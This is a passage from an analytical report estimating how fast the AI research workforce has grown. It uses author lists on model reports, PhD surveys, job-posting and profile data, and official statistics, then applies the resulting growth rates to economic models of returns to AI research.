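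If a lab had 200 researchers in 2022 and 60% of them published that year, it would have 120 authors. If it had 800 researchers in 2026 and 20% published, it would have 160. Its research staff would have quadrupled, but its author count would have risen by only a third. A larger fall in the share who publish could make it look as if the lab had stopped hiring.

The bias makes an acceleration harder to detect, since the secrecy mostly set in after 2022. It also affects the university count. A new PhD who published every year as a student and then joins a secretive lab drops out of the author lists just as they start full-time AI research. Across the whole field, this undercount offsets some, but probably not much, of the inflation from AI writing tools, because the labs employ so few of the people who publish.

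### Contributor lists on model reports

When a lab releases a major model, it often publishes a technical report that names the people who worked on the model. These lists give partial information about staffing at labs that otherwise publish little. However, the labs have changed whom they name, so the lists have grown much faster than the staff.

OpenAI is the best example because headcount figures are available for the same years as its papers. The first GPT paper, from 2018, has four authors. The table's 2020 staff figure is an estimate based on steady growth between the press and company counts before and after that year.

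| Report | Date | Names | OpenAI staff | Names as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 6 | about 100 | 6% |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 31 | about 150 | 21% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 280 | about 375 | 75% |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the number of people named in OpenAI's reports grew 2.6x a year, while the company's headcount grew 1.4x a year. On a log scale, roughly a third of the growth in names came from the increase in headcount and two thirds from OpenAI naming a larger share of its staff.

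Part of that change was real, since GPT-4 took up more of OpenAI's effort than GPT-2 had. But OpenAI also began crediting many more kinds of work. The GPT-2 paper has an ordinary author list, while the GPT-4 report lists contributors under training, evaluation and deployment, as well as communications, legal work, and pricing and finance. If half of OpenAI's staff did research, it had about 190 researchers, so at least about 90 of the report's 280 names belonged to other people.

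Meta's Llama reports are harder still to interpret. The first, in February 2023, has 14 authors. Llama 2, five months later, has 68, and Llama 3, in July 2024, has more than 500. Meta had moved the work from its research lab to a new product group in the meantime, so the lists describe different organizations. The Llama 3 report does at least give its criteria for listing people. Core contributors worked on the model for at least two thirds of the project, and other contributors for at least a fifth. The total therefore counts someone who worked on the model for a fifth of the project the same as someone who worked on it throughout.

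Google's author lists are the longest. The December 2023 report on the first Gemini models has over 1,300 names in its later versions, and the July 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has about 3,300. That is growth of around 1.8x a year, but it can't be used as a measure of Google DeepMind's headcount, because teams across Google, including Search and Cloud, worked on Gemini, and the list can grow whenever another product team joins.

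Contributor lists also omit some researchers. A Google DeepMind researcher who spent 2025 working on protein structure might not appear in a Gemini report. Anthropic publishes its Claude model reports under the company's name, with no contributor list.

Author lists would track research headcount over time much better if a lab used the same rule for whom to list in every model report, especially if it separated research from other work as the GPT-4 report did. The existing lists are still of some use for a single date, because the listed people's other papers and career histories can show whether they do research. Checking a sample of a hundred names from the GPT-4 report in this way would give a better estimate of the share who do research than the total number of names does.

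## PhD graduates entering industry

A researcher who joins a secretive lab may stop appearing as an author on papers, but if they have a recent North American PhD, a survey probably counted them when they graduated. PhD surveys cover only newcomers, but they provide a measure of supply that we can compare with the number of people the labs have hired.

### The Taulbee Survey

The main source is the Taulbee Survey, run every year since 1974 by the Computing Research Association, a North American body of university departments and research labs. It goes to departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science, computer engineering or information. The departments fill it in, so a graduate's job is known only if the department kept track of it.

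Fewer departments answer the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey than used to. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) reports replies from 157 of 314 departments, compared with 174 of 283 in 2018. The response rate rose from 50% to 62% in *Taulbee Survey 2025*, but only because the association invited far fewer departments (226). The number of replies fell again, to 141.

The departments missing from the Taulbee survey seem to be mostly small producers of PhDs. The US government's Survey of Earned Doctorates is answered by the graduates themselves and has a response rate above 90%, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). The survey's 2024 results, in NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients*, cover 2,256 people who reported their plans. The Taulbee departments awarded 2,352 doctorates in 2023–24,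 or about 2,100 without computer engineering and Canada. The two surveys define the field differently, but the half of departments in Taulbee clearly award much more than half of the doctorates.

Each graduate is listed under one of 19 named specialties, the largest of which is "artificial intelligence/machine learning", with 545 people in 2023–24. Robotics and vision, a separate specialty, had another 107, some of whom a frontier lab would surely call AI researchers. Departments gave no specialty for a further 545 graduates, coincidentally the same number as in AI. If 30% of them specialized in AI, the same share as among graduates with a listed specialty, the total number of AI PhDs was about 710.

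Of the 545 AI graduates, 308 went into industry, or 62% of the 497 whose outcomes departments knew. The share would be 57% if none of the other 48 had joined a company and 65% if all of them had, so these unknowns matter little. The graduates without a specialty are a bigger problem, because departments also didn't know the jobs of 406 of them.

Of the 308 graduates, departments listed 229 in industry research jobs and 62 in other industry jobs. The type of job was unknown for most of the rest.

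### New AI PhDs since 2018

The AI Index turns the Taulbee results into a yearly series. Its numbers are slightly lower than those above because Stanford HAI counts only graduates who took jobs in the United States or Canada, which leaves 288 of the 308. The total below includes a few people who went into government, and the last column is industry's share of that total. Each year listed is the academic year ending that summer.

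| Year | Industry | Academia | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 238 | 68% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 249 | 72% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 219 | 70% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 281 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

The pandemic may have caused the dip in 2020. The Computing Research Association's *2020 Taulbee Survey* (2021) warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between that year and earlier ones.

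Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) puts industry's share of PhD graduates for 2022 at 70.7%, while the 2026 edition puts it at 77%. Both figures refer to the same 280 graduates, but the base for the lower share also includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. On that wider base, the share for 2024 is 62.75% instead of 65%. Comparing 70.7% from the 2024 edition with 65% from the 2026 edition therefore understates the fall since 2022, giving about six percentage points instead of eight on the wider base or twelve on the narrower one.

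The series for AI graduates stops at 2024 because the Computing Research Association reorganized its 2025 edition and split up the table that showed employers by specialty. Among all computing PhDs from the 63 departments that answered the association's survey every year, the share entering industry fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then recovered to 61.4% in 2025. AI graduates may well have followed the same path, in which case the 65% for 2024 is a low point rather than the start of a longer decline.

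The fall looks real, since the totals for all responding departments also show it. *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* (Hazenbush, 2024) reports a drop from 62.5% to 57.5% in a single year, and Siek and Batten report a further drop to 54.3%.

### The move into industry before ChatGPT

In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. They also found that industry's hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. They argued that companies had come to dominate the three main inputs to AI research (computing power, data and skilled people), and through them the results.

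Their 2020 figure agrees with the 70% in the table, but later data show that the change they described was mostly over by then. Industry's share was about half in 2010, reached two thirds in 2016 and has stayed between 65% and 77% since. It peaked with the class of 2022, who graduated by that June, five months before ChatGPT came out. The commercial boom after 2022 therefore did not start the move into industry, and for the next two years new PhDs were, if anything, less likely to join a company.

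Faculty departures are harder to track because the Taulbee figures cover all computing professors and instructors, not just those in AI. In Stanford HAI's tables, 34 left for nonacademic jobs in 2018, 46 in 2021 and 66 in 2022. The number nearly doubled in four years, but 66 people were less than 1% of the 8,738 faculty at these departments. Industry hiring of AI faculty could have grown eightfold and still fit these small totals if it started from a handful of people.

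People also move from industry to faculty jobs. About 7% of the 915 faculty hired in 2022, or roughly 64, came from industry, nearly matching the number who left for it. In 2021, about 78 came from industry, well above the number who left. Universities may still have lost out, because a new instructor doesn't replace a professor who ran a large lab, and the count of departures misses professors who work for a company while keeping their university post. But a net flow close to zero has a negligible effect on the size of industry's workforce.

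### More graduates or a larger share

The number of AI PhDs entering industry can grow because universities produce more of them or because a larger share choose industry. In log points, the two effects add up:

| Growth in log points per year | 2018–2022 | 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All new AI PhDs | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Industry's share of them | 0.032 | −0.086 |
| AI PhDs entering industry | 0.137 | 0.014 |

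The number of new AI PhDs graduating from universities grew by about 11% a year both before and after 2022. Before 2022, the number entering industry grew faster, by 15% a year, because a rising share of graduates took industry jobs. Afterward that share fell, which offset almost all of the growth in graduates, and the number entering industry rose by only eight in two years.

The share of PhD graduates entering industry can't exceed 100%, so a rise from 65% could multiply the number entering by 1.53 at most, and only once. A workforce that doubled every year would grow by that factor in under eight months. If the share climbed to 100% over five years while graduate numbers rose 11% a year, the number entering industry would grow about 1.2x a year over that period, then 1.1x a year. Even this is too generous, because universities need some graduates to stay and teach.

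Much of the growth in AI graduates also comes from AI's rising share of computer science PhDs, which can't rise forever. The total number of new computer science PhDs grew only about 4% a year from 2018 to 2022, from 1,787 to 2,105. The rest of the increase came from students choosing AI over other specialties. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) puts AI's share of new computer science PhDs at 10.2% in 2010, 14.9% in 2020 and 19.1% in 2021. Across all computing doctorates with a known specialty, AI's share was about 30% in 2024. This share can still rise, but each further gain takes students away from security, systems or theory.

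The overall supply of computing PhDs may be about to level off. The 63 departments awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16% more than the year before and 51% more than in 2020. But those degrees mostly went to people who started around 2020. New PhD enrollment in computer science peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and had fallen to 1,446 by 2025, and the association suggests degree numbers may be at or near their peak.

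Higher pay can't do much to increase the supply of new AI PhDs quickly. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes companies offering graduates with no professional experience the sort of pay they used to reserve for directors and executives. Such offers can change where this year's graduates go, but someone who starts a doctorate because of them won't finish for about five years.

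The total number of new North American PhDs who have entered industry keeps growing even when the annual flow is flat. Stanford HAI's figures, summed from 2010, give 889 people by 2018, 1,697 by 2022 and 2,263 by 2024. The total grew about 18% a year from 2018 to 2022 and 15% a year from 2022 to 2024, with no sign of acceleration. Starting the sum in 2010 leaves out older PhDs and so exaggerates growth, especially in the earlier period. The sum also ignores people who later left industry.

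### One year's graduates and one year's hiring

If OpenAI was growing at its usual rate for the period, it added a little over 100 people in the year to February 2023. If half of them did research, those roughly 50 people equaled less than a fifth of the 280 AI PhDs who entered industry in 2022. OpenAI could in principle have filled all of those research positions with new graduates.

By 2026 this was no longer possible. If staff numbers grew steadily between the dated counts, OpenAI added about 2,150 people in the year to March 2026 and Anthropic about 2,000. The closest graduating class is 2025. If AI PhDs followed the pattern for all computing PhDs, with 16% more degrees and a partial recovery in the share entering industry, about 375 of them entered industry that year, roughly one-eleventh of the number of people the two labs added.

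Most of the people OpenAI and Anthropic added weren't researchers. If a fifth were research staff, the two labs took on about 830, more than twice the class of 375 graduates. Even if every graduate had joined one of the two labs, the class could have filled all the research jobs only if those jobs made up no more than 9% of the additions. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, startups and trading firms also recruit from the same class.

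Gaps in the survey could change these numbers but probably not the conclusion. Doubling the class to allow for unrecorded specialties and departments that didn't reply would raise the break-even share from 9% to 18%, still with no graduates left for anyone else. The share could also be lower, because the 4,150 are net additions, so the labs hired more people than that, and because about a quarter of AI PhDs who enter industry do so without a confirmed research job.

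The labs must therefore find most of their researchers elsewhere. The field grows when a physicist starts working on language models, but not when a lab hires a researcher from another AI employer, such as Google.

Neighboring fields also produce many PhD graduates. AI graduates were only 229 of the 604 computing PhDs who took research jobs in industry in 2024. Stanford HAI also counts US degrees in a broader set of majors relevant to AI software and hardware, including applied mathematics, electrical engineering and condensed matter physics. US universities awarded about 15,600 doctorates in those majors in 2024, nearly 29 times the number of AI PhDs in the Taulbee Survey. Most of these graduates have never trained a large model, but a lab willing to teach them can hire from a much larger pool than the number of AI specialists suggests.

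Labs can also hire people without doctorates. It is unclear how common this is because public figures on lab researchers' degrees are scarce, but OpenAI's GPT-2 paper offers a small early example. It had six authors, and according to public biographies, only two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had PhDs. Amodei's was in physics. The lead author, Alec Radford, had a bachelor's degree. Six people are not a representative sample of today's labs, but they show that frontier work did not require a doctorate in AI, even when OpenAI employed only about 100 people.

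The number of master's graduates has grown much faster than the number of PhD graduates. In majors related to AI software, US universities awarded 82% more master's degrees in 2024 than in 2022, or 1.35x a year, though growth slowed to 17% in the second year. Two thirds of these graduates were not US residents, so many need a visa before an American lab can employ them. Most are also beginners, and Anthropic, at least, now hires few junior people for technical work.

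All of these comparisons set North American graduates against companies that hire worldwide. The Taulbee Survey counts the many foreign students who earn doctorates in the United States and Canada, but not people who earn them elsewhere. Google DeepMind has a large staff in London, and Chinese labs can recruit from universities the survey doesn't cover. The world's supply of new AI PhDs is larger than the Taulbee numbers and may be growing at a different rate.

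The results also arrive late. Departments had until March 2025 to report on people who graduated between July 2023 and June 2024, the latest class with a breakdown of AI PhDs by employer. The figures for AI specialists therefore end before most of the recent hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not show a surge of new PhDs into industry during 2025 or 2026.

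## Job postings and career profiles across industry

Job postings and online career profiles are more up to date than PhD surveys, and they cover all of industry, including people without a doctorate. Several of these data series also begin before 2018. But employers and workers have used the term "AI" much more freely since ChatGPT came out, so the number of postings or profiles that mention it can grow much faster than the number of people doing AI research.

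### How data firms count AI postings

Most published figures come from Lightcast, a labor-market data company formerly called Burning Glass Technologies. It collects advertisements from employers' career pages and job boards, then removes duplicates, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026). *Complement or substitute?* (2024) reports that the data come from over 65,000 websites and that professional and technical jobs are overrepresented. This probably inflates AI's share of all postings somewhat.

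Lightcast counts a posting as an AI job if it includes at least one skill from a list of AI skills. The list changes every year and covers AI ethics and governance as well as technical work (Our World in Data, *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, 2026). The latest version has more than 300 skills, 24 of them new that year, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026*. Lightcast's count excludes jobs that aren't advertised online, so it misses researchers whom the labs recruit privately.

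The job site Indeed searches its own postings for keywords such as "machine learning", "data science" and "large language models". Researchers at the University of Maryland use a language-processing model to sort postings that the data firm LinkUp takes directly from employers' career pages. Their series contains 155 million US postings since the start of 2018, according to the university's Smith School of Business (2026).

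### AI's share of US postings since 2018

The table combines several publications, almost all based on Lightcast's data. The revised shares are calculated from growth rates in Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index*, which puts the 2025 share 55% above 2024 and 72% above 2022.

| Year | AI share as first reported | AI share after revision | Number of AI postings |
|---|---|---|---|
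| 2018 | – | – | almost 150,000 |
| 2019 | – | – | about 326,000 |
| 2020 | – | – | about 301,000 |
| 2021 | 1.7% | – | – |
| 2022 | 2.0% | 1.5% | – |
| 2023 | 1.6% | – | – |
| 2024 | 1.8% | 1.7% | – |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 2.6% | about 995,000 |
| Early 2026 | about 4% | – | – |

The 2018 number comes from OECD research summarized by Job Market Monitor (2021). The OECD used its own list of AI keywords, so the apparent doubling in 2019 comes mostly from a change of definition. The numbers for 2019 and 2020 and the share for 2021 are from earlier editions of the AI Index. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 170,881 AI postings in California, or 17.18% of the national total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide.

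The 2026 share is a rough inference from Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, which reports that AI occupations made up 0.3% of postings in the first quarter and 7% of what it calls AI adoption. If AI adoption means all postings that ask for AI skills, such postings made up about 4% of the total, though the rounded figures are consistent with a share from 3.3% to 5.4%.

*Pay and Beyond* (2025) gives a range for the years without a share, about 1% to 1.5% from 2018 until late 2022. It puts the share at nearly 3.5% by the end of 2025, well above Stanford HAI's average for that year.

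Revisions lowered the older figures, which raises the calculated growth rate. The AI share grew 1.20x a year from 2022 to 2025 on the revised figures, but 1.09x a year if the latest 2025 figure is compared with the 2.0% first reported for 2022. Lightcast also reports that the share rose by nearly 300% in a decade, which implies growth of about 1.13x a year from 2015 to 2022. The share therefore grew faster after 2022, but nearly all of the acceleration came in 2025, when it grew 1.55x, compared with about 1.05x a year from 2022 to 2024.

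AI's share of job postings varies considerably by country. In 2025 it was 4.7% in Singapore, 3.5% in Hong Kong, 3.0% in Canada, 1.9% in the United Kingdom and 1.1% in Germany. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* reports that demand for AI skills rose 20% in the United States in 2024, compared with 4% in Canada and 2% in the UK.

### The 2022–2023 downturn in technology hiring

*ChatGPT Fueling AI Job Surge Amid Overall Employment Slowdown* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, counts 29,509 AI job postings in the last quarter of 2022 and 49,577 two years later, an increase of 68%. Total US postings fell 17% over the same period, so AI's share of postings doubled. About a quarter of that rise, measured in log points, came from the fall in total postings.

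Technology companies hired unusually heavily in 2021 and 2022, then cut back. At 12 large ones tracked by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2026), hiring peaked in 2022 at 63% above its 2019 level, fell sharply in early 2023, and was 25% below the 2019 level by mid-2026. The industry laid off 262,735 people in 2023, according to layoffs.fyi data cited by SignalFire (2024).

AI jobs were part of the downturn. In *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?*, Hatton attributes the fall in AI's share of postings in 2023 to large AI employers, such as Amazon, Deloitte and Capital One, advertising fewer jobs overall. A larger share of Amazon's postings were also for drivers and packers, and a smaller share for software developers and data scientists. LinkUp's *AI Jobs* (2026) also describes employers slowing their hiring across all types of jobs, including AI, after over-hiring.

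The share and the number of job postings that mention AI diverge most in Indeed's data. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the number almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022, then fell rapidly and began to recover only in late 2023. At the end of 2025 it was 134% above its February 2020 level but still below the 2022 peak, perhaps by a fifth. Yet AI's share of all postings had reached a record 4.2%, because the total number of postings was only 6% above its 2020 level.

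The end of 2022 is therefore a poor place to divide this kind of data, because it falls partway down the slump, which lowers measured growth before that date and raises it afterward. Even so, the LinkUp series shows only a slight acceleration. BOND, an investment firm, reports in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI postings rose 448%, or 5.5-fold, from January 2018 to April 2025. If the April 2025 level was 0% to 20% above that of late 2024, AI postings grew between 1.23x and 1.27x a year up to late 2022. They grew 1.30x a year over the next two years. The small difference could easily come from starting the later period in a slump.

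The Brookings Institution found, using Lightcast data, that AI postings grew nearly 29% a year over 15 years, compared with 11% for all postings, according to CBS News. Growth of 1.3x a year is therefore close to the long-run average for AI postings, though Brookings also found that they more than doubled in the latest year.

Fewer new openings in 2023 would have made the AI workforce grow more slowly than in 2022, but it would have shrunk only if departures outnumbered hires.

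### Jobs that build AI

Most AI postings are not for people who develop AI. Lightcast finds that the majority are outside information technology (IT), and that AI occupations account for only 7% of AI adoption. A posting for a marketing manager who can use a generative AI tool counts the same as one for a researcher who trains models. Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market* reports that postings asking for generative AI skills rose ninefold outside IT between 2022 and 2024, compared with sevenfold for generative AI engineers.

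Stanford HAI's skill counts support the same conclusion. Python, the main programming language for machine learning, appeared in 258,674 AI postings in 2025, about a quarter of the total. The number of such postings grew nearly 30% that year, while the AI share of all postings grew 55%. Almost everyone who builds models uses Python, though some people who use it don't build models, so demand for model builders probably grew more slowly than AI postings as a whole.

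*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the best attempt to separate the two groups. It defines an AI development job as one that needs specialized knowledge and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. Experts labeled about 1,000 postings by hand, based on the duties described as well as the listed skills. Rathinam and Kinoshita then used keyword rules and language models to label 50,000 more, trained a classifier on them, and ran it on every US posting in Lightcast's database from January 2010 to February 2026.

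By one count, 331,445 postings in 2025 were for AI development, or 0.8% of all postings. Lightcast's one-skill rule gives about three times as many. The number and share of AI development postings both fell in 2023, so the downturn also affected jobs that build AI, but both have risen since 2024.

In a test on 108 postings, 86% of those the classifier marked as AI development were correct, and it found 96% of the actual AI development postings. But about half of the test postings were AI jobs, compared with under 1% of the full database, so even a small error rate on ordinary jobs matters more there. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary posting in 500, a quarter of the 331,445 postings it identified would be mistakes. A constant error rate would affect the estimated number of AI postings more than their growth rate.

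The classifier labeled 94% of postings for machine learning engineers as AI development, compared with 66% for general "artificial intelligence engineers" and 52% for data scientists. "Machine learning engineer" is therefore a more reliable title to count by than the newer "AI engineer".

Even AI development is broader than research, since it includes people who build applications on existing models, the data engineers who supply them, and some project managers. Few data series track narrower job titles, and most of those start after 2022. SignalFire reports that since ChatGPT's launch, AI and machine learning engineers' share of engineering has grown 39% and research engineers' share 28%, or roughly 1.10x and 1.07x a year. These are shares of engineering, where hiring has fallen. If they are shares of hiring at the 12 large companies, where total hiring has more than halved since its 2022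 peak, those companies may now hire fewer machine learning engineers than they did then.

### What career profiles add

Career profiles show who holds a job, whereas postings show whom employers want to hire. Most profile data come from LinkedIn, where people write their own entries. Firms such as Revelio Labs turn these entries into employment records with a job title, an employer, and start and end dates. Revelio also links each employer to its parent company, as *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) describes, so a study can treat a group's subsidiaries as one firm. This is useful for financial analysis, but it would combine Google DeepMind's staff with the rest of Alphabet's.

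SignalFire, which tracks more than 650 million people, leaves Meta's AI staff out of its comparisons of AI labs because they have no LinkedIn company page separate from Meta's.

Career profiles are a reasonable guide to broad labor trends. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) cites studies in which LinkedIn indicators correlate well with official statistics, though with biases by country, age and sector. Profiles are less reliable for recent changes because many entries are out of date. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks* notes that the Revelio Labs data are less complete for job moves after 2022. A comparison of moves before and after that year would therefore understate the later ones, making an acceleration harder to detect.

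Relabeling biases the comparison the other way. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 engineers call themselves AI engineers in 2022 and 250 do in 2026, though none has changed jobs. A count of profiles by title would show the AI staff growing 2.5-fold. *Pay and Beyond* estimates that jobs asking for AI skills pay almost 30% more than similar jobs that don't, which gives people a strong incentive to relabel themselves. Relabeling should distort counts less if they use established research titles rather than "AI engineer", or if they check what people have produced.

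Rathinam and Kinoshita combine both kinds of data to estimate that 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. They multiply the number of workers in each occupation by the share of its job postings that are for AI development. They assume that AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs as of openings. When an occupation shifts toward AI, openings change before the existing workforce does, so the estimate is probably too high. It is also more than double Zeki's 2025 count of 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the country. The estimate covers a single date, so it gives no growth rate.

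### Growth in research and engineering staff

Zeki has also produced the closest thing to a count of research staff at the leading companies. Its data, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), cover 20,900 people at ten companies in August 2026. The data include research scientists, research engineers, machine learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", and exclude managers, interns, customer-facing staff and non-technical staff.

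| Since 2022 | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Research and engineering hiring, whole sector | 1.23x |
| Google DeepMind, research and engineering staff | 1.27x |
| OpenAI, research and engineering staff | 1.97x |
| Anthropic, research and engineering staff | 2.52x |

OpenAI's rate is a little below that of its total headcount, which grew 2.2x a year between February 2023 and March 2026. If the two rates cover the same period, the share of OpenAI's staff in these roles fell by about a third. If the share started at one half, it would now be around 34%, within the 20% to 40% range that seemed plausible from the company's job postings. Anthropic's headcount grew about 3.0x a year from the start of 2023 to September 2026, and the same comparison suggests that its share roughly halved, though the starting count of 85 people makes this less certain.

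Both labs' research staff therefore seem to have grown very quickly, even excluding sales and support teams. The main weakness is that both companies give the title "member of technical staff" to many engineers who build products. Zeki may also miss people with little public presence, who could be more common at secretive labs. For DeepMind, the 1.27x would be too high if Zeki counted the Google Brain staff who joined in 2023 as growth.

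The sector's 1.23x is the most important number for industry as a whole but is ambiguous, because Nolan describes it as growth in hiring and the other three rates as growth in headcount. If the ten companies' staff also grew 1.23x a year, they had about 9,800 people in these roles at the end of 2022 and have since added about 11,000. In that case, the companies other than those three must have grown more slowly than 1.23x on average. Zeki's published rates all start in 2022, so they don't show whether the sector has grown faster since then than it did before.

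AI hiring grew faster than overall hiring in most countries in 2025, by about 10% in Canada and 32% in Indonesia, according to LinkedIn data reported by Stanford HAI. Because the labor market was weak, AI hiring could have outpaced overall hiring without growing much.

### Moves between labs

Labs also grow by hiring from each other, which doesn't change the total number of researchers. If 100 people move from a lab with 2,000 researchers to one with 200, the smaller lab grows 50% and the larger one shrinks 5%. The average of the two growth rates is 22.5%, even though there are still 2,200 researchers.

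Anthropic has gained the most from such moves. SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire notes that some imbalance is to be expected, since Anthropic was newer and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. But size explains only part of the imbalance with OpenAI, which had about twice as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2024. If staff at both companies had been equally likely to switch, moves to Anthropic would have outnumbered moves to OpenAI by only about 2 to 1.

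These ratios don't show how many people moved. A ratio of 8 to 1 could mean that 8 engineers moved in one direction and 1 in the other, or 400 and 50. The ratios also come from self-reported LinkedIn profiles, which SignalFire warns may have errors or missing dates.

The flow has continued, according to Zeki's newer figures. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% of the departures therefore did not change the industry's total headcount. Others founded companies. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence.

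DeepMind is still growing, but departures now offset more of its hiring. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined it in these roles for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about 2 to 1. In 2025 the ratio was 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI, 22 to 1 at Anthropic and 3 to 1 at Meta. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives a lower ratio for Meta, 2 to 1, based on SignalFire's data on engineers of all kinds.

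New labs are an extreme case because they start with no staff. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had built a team of 60 for her startup Thinking Machines, including 20 people from OpenAI. In January 2026, Thinking Machines was losing researchers, including one who was going to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Counting hires at the two companies without subtracting departures would record a person who left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and then returned as two new researchers.

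A move between employers can even temporarily reduce the amount of research done. Google DeepMind reportedly has agreements that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, and pays them not to work during that time. It may count them in its headcount throughout.

Hires from outside AI add to the total AI workforce, but their number is unknown. SignalFire lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the payments company Stripe as major sources of staff for the labs. Neither SignalFire nor Zeki has published a split of the labs' hires by whether they already worked on AI, which is needed to calculate how much the labs' growth adds to the whole workforce.

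### Official occupational statistics

Government statistics avoid most of the problems with self-chosen labels, because statisticians assign each worker to a standard occupation. They also count the whole workforce, so a move between labs does not change the total. However, no official occupation corresponds to AI researcher.

The closest US occupational category to AI researcher is "computer and information research scientists". The Bureau of Labor Statistics put their number at about 32,000 in 2018, 36,500 in 2022 and 40,000 in 2024, or growth of 3% to 4% a year until 2022 and about 5% a year after that. This is one of the few series that cover a research job title both before and after 2022, and it shows only a slight acceleration. But it includes university and government researchers and people who study subjects such as databases or computer security, and it excludes the many lab employees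 whom the bureau would class as software developers or data scientists.

Douglas and Verstyuk's 2025 model of AI progress uses a much broader occupation, "computer systems analysts and computer scientists". The data run from 1970 to 2022 and come from IPUMS, a project that makes census and survey records comparable over time. The series can cover this whole period because it uses the 1990 occupational categories throughout. The occupation includes people whose work has nothing to do with AI, such as those who plan a company's payroll software.

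Douglas and Verstyuk plot the series but don't state an annual growth rate. They report that the occupation grew faster than the overall US workforce, but that its growth has slowed substantially since 2000. Their data stop in 2022, so they don't cover the period after ChatGPT's release.

Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that the occupation is too broad, but argue that this does no harm as long as AI researchers remain a fixed proportion of it. That assumption is doubtful for recent years, because AI's share of all US postings grew about 13% a year between 2015 and 2022. If AI's share of this occupation grew at the same pace, the number of people working on AI grew about 13% a year faster than the series. The true correction is probably smaller, because part of the rise in postings reflects employers asking for familiarity with AI, but the series almost certainly understates how fast AI research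 labor grew before 2022.

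## Estimates of research labor growth in economic models of AI progress

Economists who model AI progress need a growth rate for research labor to work out how much each added researcher contributes. If algorithms improve at a given pace, each added researcher contributes less when the number of researchers doubles every year than when it grows by 10% a year. Most recent models put growth between 2x and 3x a year, and nearly all rely on the same collection of staff counts.

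### From headcount growth to returns

The models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much computing power to reach the same performance, and let $R$ be research effort. Then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. It rises with research effort, but usually less than proportionally, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work ($\lambda$ below 1). It falls as efficiency rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first ($\beta$ above 0). The constant $\delta$ only sets the scale.

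It is hard to measure $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, but the models mostly need just their ratio. If efficiency grows at a steady rate $g_A$ while research effort grows at a steady rate $g_R$, the two forces must cancel, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$. Rearranging gives

$$\text{returns to research} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

Returns of 2 mean that efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same ratio without assuming that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are constant.

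If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency would let the same chips do twice as much research. With returns above 1, the extra research would more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find, so progress would keep speeding up. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Progress would slow down if returns were below 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows 0.92 log points a year and research labor 0.86. This implies returns to research of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold for an intelligence explosion. If research labor had grown only 0.30 log points a year (1.35x), the same efficiency growth would imply returns of about 3.1. Overestimating headcount growth therefore makes an explosion look less likely than it is.

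### Where the growth rates come from

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's staff has grown by 0.85 log points a year since November 2022. Epoch AI published the article, so the staff counts probably come from Epoch's database. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also uses Epoch AI's data. According to Tadepalli, the paper puts headcount growth at AI labs since ChatGPT's release at about 140% a year, which is 2.4x, or 0.88 log points. Tadepalli's own estimate of 0.86 is the average of these two figures.

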